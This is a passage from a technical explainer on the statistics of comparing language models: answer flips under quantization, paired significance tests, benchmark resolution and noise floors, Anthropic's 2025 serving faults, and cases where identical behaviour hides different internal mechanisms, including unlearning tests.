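In *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), Rababah, Qamar and colleagues tested four models on Winogrande, a benchmark where the model chooses which of two things a sentence refers to. Vicuna-7B scored 0.52 both before and after quantization to 6-bit weights, but its "correctness agreement" was only 0.294.

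Correctness agreement here means the share of items that both versions get right, so the 29.4% figure does not count items that both get wrong. With this figure and the two accuracies, we can calculate the share of items that only one version gets right and the share that both get wrong.

| | Quantized model correct | Quantized model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 29.4% | 22.6% | 52% |
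| Original wrong | 22.6% | 25.4% | 48% |
| Total | 52% | 48% | 100% |

The two versions had the same result on 54.8% of items, and the other 45.2% flipped. Rababah and colleagues misread their own measure when they discuss another model, Mistral-7B. They infer a flip rate of 31.8% on ARC, a set of school science questions, from a correctness agreement of 0.682. But correctness agreement counts only items that both versions got right, so the other 31.8% includes items that both got wrong. Given the two versions' accuracies of 80.8% and 71.0%, the flip rate was 15.4%.

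Two unrelated models will also agree on many items by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which the two models had the same result, and $P_e$ is the share expected if their results were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For Vicuna, $P_e = 0.52^2 + 0.48^2 \approx 0.501$ and $P_o = 0.548$, which gives a kappa of about 0.095; the paper's figure is 0.106. Both values are close to 0, so the original model's results barely helped predict which items the quantized model would get right.

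Disagreement on about half the items is expected when a model scores 52% on questions with two options, because it knows hardly any of the answers, and two people who guess throughout would disagree about as often. Agreement was much higher where the models knew more. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, Mistral-7B had a kappa of 0.877.

Quantization is probably not the only cause of Vicuna's flips either. At 8 bits, the mildest compression, Mistral fell from 80.8% to 71.0% on ARC, while Vicuna rose from 59.4% to 69.9%. Going from 8 bits to 4 then changed these scores by less than one percentage point. This pattern suggests that something else in the test setup, such as the software, differed between the original and quantized models.

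### Three ways to gain two points

A new version of a model that scores two percentage points higher may have improved slightly on every item, improved a lot on a few items and stayed the same on the rest, or improved on many items and got worse on almost as many. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to find out which of these happens with a method clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed.

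Each model answered 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times each. For item $i$, let $p_{i,1}$ and $p_{i,2}$ be the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions. The Reliable Change Index is

$$\mathrm{RCI}_i = \frac{p_{i,2} - p_{i,1}}{S_{\text{diff}}},$$

where $S_{\text{diff}}$ estimates how large a difference random variation typically produces. Cacioli calculated it from how consistent each model's repeated answers were. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which is meant to happen by chance only 5% of the time.

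| Update | Accuracy | Items improved | Items worsened | No reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 37.0% to 38.6% | 11.0% | 10.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 (7 and 8 billion weights) | 44.9% to 47.7% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 72.0% |

Both updates fit the third pattern. Each had a net gain because its large gains outweighed its large losses. Among the reliably changed items, Llama 3.1 lost more than it gained in physics, and Qwen 3 did so in law. Someone who upgraded for the higher average could have got a worse model for their own subject.

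But the threshold is too lenient for many of these items. It uses one $S_{\text{diff}}$ for the whole benchmark, which is small because many items are always right or always wrong. For Llama, a change of two answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. If a model has a 50% chance on an item both before and after an update, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least two about half the time. The paper also reports conflicting numbers of changed items for Llama, 426 in some places and 591 in others.

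The Qwen result is much harder to explain as noise, because at least half of its 560 changed items moved by nine or ten answers out of ten.

For the two Llama versions, Cacioli also compared the index with the usual method of taking one answer per item at a temperature of zero. Of the 329 items that flipped on a single run, 83 showed no reliable change over ten answers. Another 179 items changed reliably without flipping. These figures depend on the lenient threshold, but they illustrate how one answer per item can miss a large change in the model's chance of success.

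### Why answers flip

The margin of an answer is the log probability of the model's first choice minus that of the runner-up, so a margin close to zero means a near tie. If quantization pushes the margin below zero, the answer changes.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization shrinks margins. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarises their account, the new margin $m'$ is roughly a linear function of the old one,

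$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

with $c$ usually below 1, and this line predicts the flip rates of 16 language models. Shrinking alone can't change an answer, because a fraction of a positive number is still positive. But it brings answers closer to a tie, where a small shift or random error is enough. With $c = 0.8$ and $b = -0.1$, a margin of 2 becomes 1.5 and the answer survives. A margin of 0.1 becomes −0.02 and the answer changes.

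Other evidence on shrinking is mixed. *Sirius-Tiamat* tests the account on Laya, a small model that picks from a list of options. After its weights were rounded, $c$ stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, but $b$ moved from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the random error grew. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that compression lowered the margins of near-tied next-token choices about as often as it raised them. *HiFA4* (2026) reports narrower margins after 4-bit quantization, even on questions that the model still answered correctly. How margins move may depend on the model and the compression method.

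These studies agree much better on where flips occur: they are more common among answers with small margins or low confidence. *The Vulnerability Window* treats the effect of quantization as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to each margin $m$. The probability of a flip is then $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 31% for a margin of half a standard deviation, 16% for one and 2.3% for two. In 30 combinations of reward models and quantization methods, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had margins below two standard deviations. For Laya, 23.4% of the least confident fifth of answers changed, compared with 2.6% of the most confident fifth, averaged over six kinds of compression.

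Small margins also help explain why gains and losses nearly cancel. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more often. This helps offset the fact that a wrong answer can change to another wrong one, which produces no gain. When Dutta and colleagues quantized the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct answers on MMLU changed, as did 13.2% of its incorrect ones.

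If such a model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, about 30 of its correct answers would become wrong and about 53 of its wrong answers would change. If those 53 landed at random on one of the three other options, about 18 would become correct, and accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues found that more than a third usually become correct, which brings the gains closer to the losses. Their conference paper, *Accuracy is not all you need*, also reports that random noise in the weights produces flips, so flips can occur without the model learning anything new.

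### When flips between near-tied answers matter

If flips mostly affect answers that the model was unsure of, they are often harmless. Laya got only 37% of 800 public benchmark questions right before compression. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 171 answers, of which 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and 71 were wrong both times. A user who had no reason to trust these answers before compression has lost very little. Flips also do little harm when a system sends uncertain answers to a person for checking, or when the choice is between two equally good wordings.

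Near ties matter when someone needs consistent decisions. If a bank's model scored approval only slightly above refusal for a loan application, the applicant will still care if an update reverses the decision.

They also matter when the average combines different kinds of harm. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) studied 50 quantized models in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* and found cases where up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased without changing the overall bias score. As expected from the argument, uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. If the new biased responses concern one group of people and the corrected ones another, the first group is worse off and the overall score will not show it.

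Changes to uncertain answers do not always cancel out. *QuantiBias* (2026) reports that quantized models kept refusing overtly harmful requests, where refusal is the most likely response by a wide margin, while their open-ended answers became more biased. An evaluator who tested only refusals would have missed the increase in bias.

In longer tasks, small changes have more chances to do damage, because every word or action becomes part of the input for the next. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with many flips on multiple-choice questions also did worse on MT-Bench, a test of written conversation judged by GPT-4. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes agents whose overall score did not reflect the damage from quantization. Nearly all the extra failures were of kinds the original models already made. For example, Gemma-4 already tended to call plausible but nonexistent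 tools, and it did so more often after quantization.

A flip on an item with a wide margin is stronger evidence of a real change, because noise of the usual size would rarely produce one. Flips that cluster in one subject or run mostly in one direction are also stronger evidence. Even restarting a server can flip a few answers, so the evaluator should compare the flip rate with the rate between two runs of the same model. If the rates are similar and the flips are scattered among near ties, the evaluator has little reason to think the model has changed. If a model goes from answering all ten questions in a group of law questions correctly to answering none correctly, a lawyer should not treat the two versions as the same, even if the new one has a higher average.

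## How small a difference a benchmark can detect

Two equally good models rarely get the same score, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions someone might ask, and a model may answer the same question differently on another run. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a gap between two scores is larger than chance would produce. If a real difference is small enough, a benchmark of a given size will usually fail to detect it.

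### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will find with a stated probability, usually 80%. To derive it, suppose that each of two models answers its own random sample of $n$ questions and that both have an accuracy of about $p$. Each score then has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The variances of independent scores add up, so the standard error of the gap, which measures its typical random error, is

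$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Evaluators usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, which means ignoring any gap below 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, random error would push the measured gap below the threshold half the time. For the gap to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $\delta = (1.96+0.84)\,SE$ and solving for $n$ gives

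$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a two-point gap near 50% accuracy requires $0.5 \times 7.84 / 0.0004 = 9{,}800$ questions per model. Halving the gap quadruples the number, so a one-point gap requires 39,200.

### Asking both models the same questions

An evaluator needs far fewer questions if both models answer the same ones. Give each item a value of 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 if their results match. The average of these values is the gap between the scores. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of the items, the variance of one value is $d - \delta^2$, which is close to $d$ when the gap is small. The number of shared items needed is therefore

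$$N \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

If the models disagree on 10% of items, detecting a two-point gap takes 1,960 items. Two models with 50% accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on half the items, and the formula then gives 9,800 again. Pairing helps because models tend to get the same questions wrong. An easy set of shared questions raises both scores, so it affects the gap much less than an easy set given to only one model would.

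Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is typically close to $p(1-p)$. That is half the variance for separate samples of questions, so testing both models on the same questions roughly halves the number of questions needed. The reduction is larger for two versions of one model, because their results usually differ on fewer questions.

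McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the items on which the models disagree. Suppose an update flips 100 results in a benchmark of 1,000 items. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so the number of losses should be around 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A result of 64 losses and 36 gains would be strong evidence of a decline, even though the score fell by only 2.8 percentage points. But the test detects only a net change, so it cannot separate assistants A and B from the earlier example, which differ on 40 questions, 20 in each direction. Adding more questions in the same proportions would not help.

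Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a one-sided version of this test on compressed models. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 scored 0.29 points lower on 20,282 items when some intermediate values were stored in 8 bits, with 4.2% of results flipped. This drop was statistically significant. By the formula above, the test's minimum detectable effect is about 0.4 points, so a repeat with new questions could easily miss a drop of 0.29. Kübler and colleagues also flag a model if any one of three related tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%.

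Evaluators can also reduce noise by collecting several answers to each question. Wang distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers. Averaging reduces only prediction noise, which was usually the larger of the two in Wang's data. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming tasks, the gap was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task and 3.5 after averaging the results of five successive saved versions from each run. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

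### Leaderboard gaps that are too small

Many published rankings depend on gaps that their benchmarks are too small to detect reliably. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measures this with a resolution ratio,

$$q = \frac{N}{N^*},$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the benchmark and $N^*$ is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% probability. A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark is too small for that gap.

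Kotawala applied the ratio to five open-weight models on four Open LLM Leaderboard tasks and found that 11 of the 40 pairwise comparisons were unresolved.

| Gap between the two scores | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 items but could not resolve four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on a public leaderboard were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

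A ratio $q$ below 1 doesn't show that two models are equally good, which would require testing whether the gap between them is within a set margin. The gap can still be statistically significant, because $q \geq 1$ requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, while ordinary significance requires only 1.96. On HellaSwag, for example, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 items, which gives a $q$ of about one half. That difference is barely significant by one common test ($p = 0.049$) and not significant by another ($p = 0.054$).

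The number of unresolved gaps on MMLU-Pro also depends on whether the evaluator wants to generalize beyond its 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent items would be enough to detect. But much of the gap came from particular subjects. If the 14 subjects are a sample from a wider range, the 12,032 items provide only as much information about this gap as roughly 380 independent items would, and the number needed, $N^*$, rises to 13,621. This correction raises the number of unresolved gaps from four to six, but an evaluator who cares only about these 14 subjects doesn't need it.

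Kotawala also warns about a shortcut for planning paired tests, which multiplies the number of items from a calculator for separate samples by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, a paired test needs 1,028 shared items to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The shortcut gives nearly the same number if the calculator returns 1,471 items per model, since $1{,}471 \times 0.7 \approx 1{,}030$. But if the calculator returns 736, because it includes the random error of only one of the two scores, the shortcut gives 515 items, and the chance of detecting the gap falls to about 51%.

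Kotawala attributes the lower figure to Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr, all widely used. But a calculator for two separate samples should give the higher figure, as the first formula in this section does. Users can check their own calculator with this example.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how much a benchmark's results change when nothing meant to matter has been altered. The most obvious source is random sampling of tokens. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, chosen so that about 20% of results would flip each time. At a temperature of zero, quantizing the same model's weights to 4 bits flipped 20.6%. Sampling at 0.3 therefore flips about as many results with no change to the model as this quantization does.

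Answers can also change at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers at each step, so a sum can depend on the order of its additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order can depend on how many requests the server processes together and on the kernel, the routine that carries out an operation on the chip. When Kübler and colleagues simply reran the same 8-billion-weight model, 1.3% of its results flipped. Changing the serving software, the type of chip or the number of chips flipped 2.4% to 2.8%.

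Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, compared several of these sources with quantization. They tested two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a fixed list, Clef-flash (9 billion weights) and Clef (27 billion). Both models faced the same 2,400 decisions under every condition, 200 from each of 12 public tasks. The researchers counted every change in the chosen option, including changes from one wrong answer to another. They compared each quantized version with the 16-bit original in the same serving program, either llama.cpp or vLLM, so that a change of program would not add to the count.

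| Difference between the two runs | Changed decisions, Clef-flash | Changed decisions, Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Different serving program, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of eight instead of one | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit quantization (two methods) | 21 and 51 | 25 and 39 |
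| 4-bit quantization (two methods) | 139 and 139 | 84 and 136 |

Four-bit quantization had a clearly larger effect than any source of noise. The milder 8-bit method changed only about as many decisions as restarting a 4-bit model in vLLM. But the 8-bit version ran in llama.cpp, where restarting the 16-bit model changed nothing, so quantization probably caused its 21 and 25 changed decisions.

The noise floor is uncertain. When the researchers started the 4-bit version of Clef in vLLM a third time, that run differed from the second on 4 decisions and from the first on 22, and they could not determine why. Both models come from one family and ran on one machine, so other systems may have quite different floors. An evaluator should measure the floor for the exact version being tested, restarting it more than once.

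Counting changed decisions can reveal a difference that accuracy would miss. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit method, NVFP4, lowered Clef's accuracy by 0.65 points. A test of 2,400 decisions, with about 5% of results flipping, has a minimum detectable effect of 1.3 points, so it would probably have missed this loss. But NVFP4 changed 136 decisions on the smaller test, while no source of noise changed more than 22, so the count still showed that the model had changed. The count doesn't show whether the model got worse. The other 4-bit method changed 1,000 of Clef's decisions on the full set, of which 436 became wrong and 430 became right.

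### Questions that separate nothing

A question that two models both always get right, or both always get wrong, doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose two models score 50% and 60% on 100 hard questions. If the evaluator adds 900 questions that both always answer correctly, the scores become 95% and 96%. The gap shrinks from ten points to one, and its standard error also shrinks tenfold, so the larger benchmark is no better at detecting the difference, even though it has ten times as many questions to run.

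Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, describes how much each question can reveal. It gives a model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$ on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly, and $a$ is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the curve rises around $b$. When guessing is impossible, so that $c=0$, the item's information about the model's ability is

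$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(\theta)\bigl(1-P(\theta)\bigr).$$

An item's information is largest when its difficulty equals the model's ability, so that the model succeeds half the time. With $a=1$, the information is then 0.25. If the model's ability is three units above the difficulty, it succeeds 95% of the time and the information falls to 0.045. The standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of the total information. A hundred well-matched items therefore give a standard error of 0.2, while it would take more than 550 of the easy items to reach the same standard error. Raising the discrimination to $a=2$ increases the information of a well-matched item to 1 but lowers that of the easy item to 0.01, because the model almost never fails it.

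As models improve, more of a benchmark's items become too easy for them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest level it seems to allow. They examined 60 benchmarks using the gap between the first and fifth best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right].$$

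An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with its standard error. Twenty-nine benchmarks had high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of these reached 0.9. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats sample size. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items as the sample size when calculating the standard error, so a benchmark with 10,000 items counts as having 100. If its best score is 90% and its fifth best is 88%, the index is 0.82, which they class as high. With all 10,000 items, it would be practically zero. When they used the full number of items, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their study is therefore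 better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so it can be high when the best models all do equally badly.

A benchmark can spread models' scores widely and still miss small differences between them. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) rated benchmarks partly by how widely eleven models' scores spread relative to the average. On this measure, AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) received 0.74 and MATH-500 (500 problems) received 0.16. But if two models disagree on 20% of the problems, the minimum detectable effect is about 23 points for AIME and 5.6 for MATH-500. The models scored from 0% to 53% on AIME and from 49% to 87% on MATH-500, so MATH-500 can reliably separate more levels of performance within its narrower range.

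Evaluators can save work by keeping only the most informative items. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as either knowing or not knowing the answer to each item. It defines an item's discrimination as the difference in the correct answer's plausibility between these two states. Discrimination is low if the correct answer is plausible even in the not-knowing state. In the best of the paper's tests on five benchmarks, 2.5% of the items were enough to estimate the full score accurately.

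A shortened benchmark may miss a new kind of change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro and found that 5,604 of the 12,032 items never flipped. They suggest leaving such items out when testing compressed models. The remaining items captured 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by 4-bit quantization, but the 356 lost flips were probably among the most informative, because the original model's results on those items had been stable.

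### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

These limits mattered in practice when faults affected Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic found three overlapping problems in its infrastructure.

- From August 5, the company's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the system distributed traffic on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much worse results than others. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished extending the fix to all platforms on September 18.
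- On August 25, a faulty setting on one type of chip began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.
- In the same week, new code for choosing tokens exposed an older fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip. The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, reversed the change there on September 4, and later did the same for other models that might have been affected.

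Anthropic gives several reasons why it was slow to detect the degradation. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen problems. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

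The formulas show how hard the first fault would have been to see in a score. Suppose a healthy model answers 80% of questions correctly and the fault turns 0.8% of all answers from right to wrong. The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting this drop.

| Comparison of the faulty and healthy systems | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Separate questions for each system | 39,200 per system |
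| Same questions, 20% of results flip by chance | 25,500 |
| Same questions, 1.3% of results flip by chance | 2,600 |
| Same questions, no results flip by chance | 200 |

In the last row, a single changed result would prove that something was wrong, so the evaluator needs only enough items to encounter the fault once. At the 16% rate, about 120 separate questions per system would be enough, but only if the test ran during that hour.

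These numbers assume that the fault ruins every affected answer. If Claude recovered in nine out of ten affected cases, the score would fall by 0.08 points, and a comparison that gave each system different questions would need 3.9 million questions per system. If the test requests bypassed the faulty routing, the benchmark could not detect the fault with any number of questions. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

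It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added checks for unexpected characters. These checks raise almost no false alarms, because a working model rarely puts Thai words in an English answer. If one answer in a thousand contained a Thai word, a check of 3,000 answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if the benchmark score had not changed.

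## Identical behaviour from different internal mechanisms

All the tests so far compare outputs, but two systems can give the same output probabilities for every possible input and still work differently inside. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) illustrates this with addition on a five-hour clock, where 3 + 4 makes 2. One program stores a separate list of logits for each of the 25 pairs of numbers, while another applies a single rule to all of them. Altering one stored list changes only one answer, but altering the rule changes all 25.

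Lžičař measures this difference by counting the independent ways in which small changes to a program can alter its predictions. On a clock with $p$ hours, each answer has $p$ logits, but adding the same number to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so only $p-1$ independent changes affect the predictions. The lookup program has $p^2$ separate lists of logits, which allow $p^2(p-1)$ independent changes, while the rule allows only $p-1$. With five hours, the lookup program allows 100 and the rule allows 4.

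Measurements on trained networks gave the same numbers, 100 independent changes for an ordinary network and 4 for a network designed around one shared rule. But an ordinary network with random weights also had 100, so the count doesn't show what a network has learned. The count also depends on which changes the engineer allows. When Lžičař considered only changes that affect all the answers together, the ordinary network's count fell to 4 as well.

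### Two networks with the same input-output law

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks that differ in integrated information, written $\varphi$, which some scientists connect with consciousness. To calculate $\varphi$, one considers every way of cutting a system's connections and works out how much each cut would weaken the system's power to constrain its own past and future states. $\varphi$ is the loss, in bits, from the cut that does the least damage per severed connection. If signals travel in only one direction, blocking the other direction has no effect, so $\varphi$ is zero.

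Each network has four units that are either on or off. In the recurrent network, every unit takes input from the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on, with occasional errors. The other is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the one before it with 69.7% accuracy. The experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output unit two steps later.

In the recurrent network, the output unit reads units 2, 3 and 4, each of which has just read the three others. The input therefore reaches the output by three routes, and the starting values of units 2, 3 and 4 reach it by two routes each. Since only odd and even matter, two routes cancel out, and the output depends on the input alone. If a unit is right with probability $p$, its fidelity is $2p-1$, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect unit. Fidelities multiply along the way, so

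$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.155 \approx 0.394^2.$$

The four factors on the left belong to the recurrent units, and 0.394 is the fidelity of each of the two copying steps in the chain. In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, but $\varphi$ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at this delay can't tell the networks apart, however many trials they run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that fails in 10% of them. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin of this kind. The match holds only for that delay, and a different recording or intervention can break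 it.

Internal differences also arise without anyone designing them. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which hidden units carried the answer, they ran each network on two sequences, copied the values of some units from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. In ten networks, copying two of the six units was enough to produce the expected answer more than 90% of the time. Nineteen networks needed three units and one needed four.

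Language models can also produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Three models from one family named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, were enough to carry the answer, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion weights needed three.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

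A difference in mechanism may also affect what a network can become. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can therefore check that two networks agree on every input, which is impossible for a language model.

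One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The software then produced variations on their picks. After many generations, one lineage produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout but random weights and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce that skull, and the two pictures look identical.

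The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, some weights control recognisable features, so changing one opens the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Left-right symmetry also appears early in the bred network's hidden units and persists through its layers, but the trained network produces it only at the output.

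Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as the shape of half a face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They compare it to badly written software full of copied code, where a programmer who fixes an error in one copy has to find all the others.

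Kumar and colleagues argue that a network's internal organisation matters even when the skull looks right, because the network needs well-organised internals to build on what it has learned. A network that represents symmetry once can turn the skull into other plausible faces, while one that has memorised the two halves separately has to learn every change twice.

The experiment supports this for three pictures. The comparison also favours the bred networks, because Picbreeder makes small random changes and lets people choose among the results. Lines of networks whose pictures varied in attractive ways were more likely to survive, so we should expect the surviving networks' weights to control attractive variations.

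The case is much weaker for large language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. A good benchmark could catch that difference in behaviour. They argue that such signs may disappear as models grow while the fracture remains, but showing that it remains would then require other evidence. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) offers some, linking the quality of a network's representation to how much it forgets when it learns something new.

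### Suppressed and removed knowledge

The question arises most often when developers want a model to lose something it has learned, for reasons such as a privacy request, a copyright dispute or a concern about dangerous knowledge. Retraining a large model without the unwanted data is usually too expensive, so developers modify the existing model, a process called machine unlearning, and test it on the unwanted material. A low score may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still has it but no longer expresses it.

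Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that these are different goals and need different tests. Suppression is about what a model says. Unlearning, as they use the word, means removing the influence of particular training data, and its standard of comparison is a model trained from scratch without those data. If $\Theta'$ is the modified model and $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, approximate unlearning requires

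$$\mathrm{Dist}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\bigr) \leq \tau.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution over the random outcomes of training, Dist is a distance measure, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. By this standard, the lowest score isn't always the best, because the retrained model may still answer some of the questions correctly. The definition also covers indirect effects. If a model learned mathematical reasoning from unauthorised examples, making it refuse those problems doesn't remove the skill it gained from them.

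Yoon and colleagues allow the distance to be measured either in the weights or in behaviour. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show how much that choice matters. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another with the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on texts in both languages, until the two agreed almost perfectly. As a control, they trained a randomly initialised network to do the same.

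All three models now behaved as if they had never seen Korean. When Lee and colleagues gave each the same further training on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the other two. The new network learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. The results were similar when they replaced Korean with multiplication and division. The formerly bilingual model would pass a test of unlearning based on its outputs, although its weights still held something that made Korean easier to learn.

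The control also suggests a remedy, which is to train a new network on the unlearned model's outputs. When Lee and colleagues did this with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning, the new networks learned the wanted abilities but mostly not the unwanted ones.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared several unlearning methods with retraining, using a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They made the network forget one class and also trained ten networks from scratch without that class. They compared the networks' internal representations using a similarity index that equals 1 when the representations have the same geometry, even if the hidden units are in a different order.

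The table shows each network's accuracy on the forgotten class, its average similarity to the retrained networks on images of that class, and the effect of further training on five of those images. A network counted as recovered if it reached 90% accuracy on the class.

| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class | Similarity to retrained networks | Runs that recovered | Rounds of training needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
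|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00% | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44 to 48 | 36% to 58% |
| SSD | 0.00% | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25 to 35 | 79% to 83% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15 to 16 | 77% to 78% |
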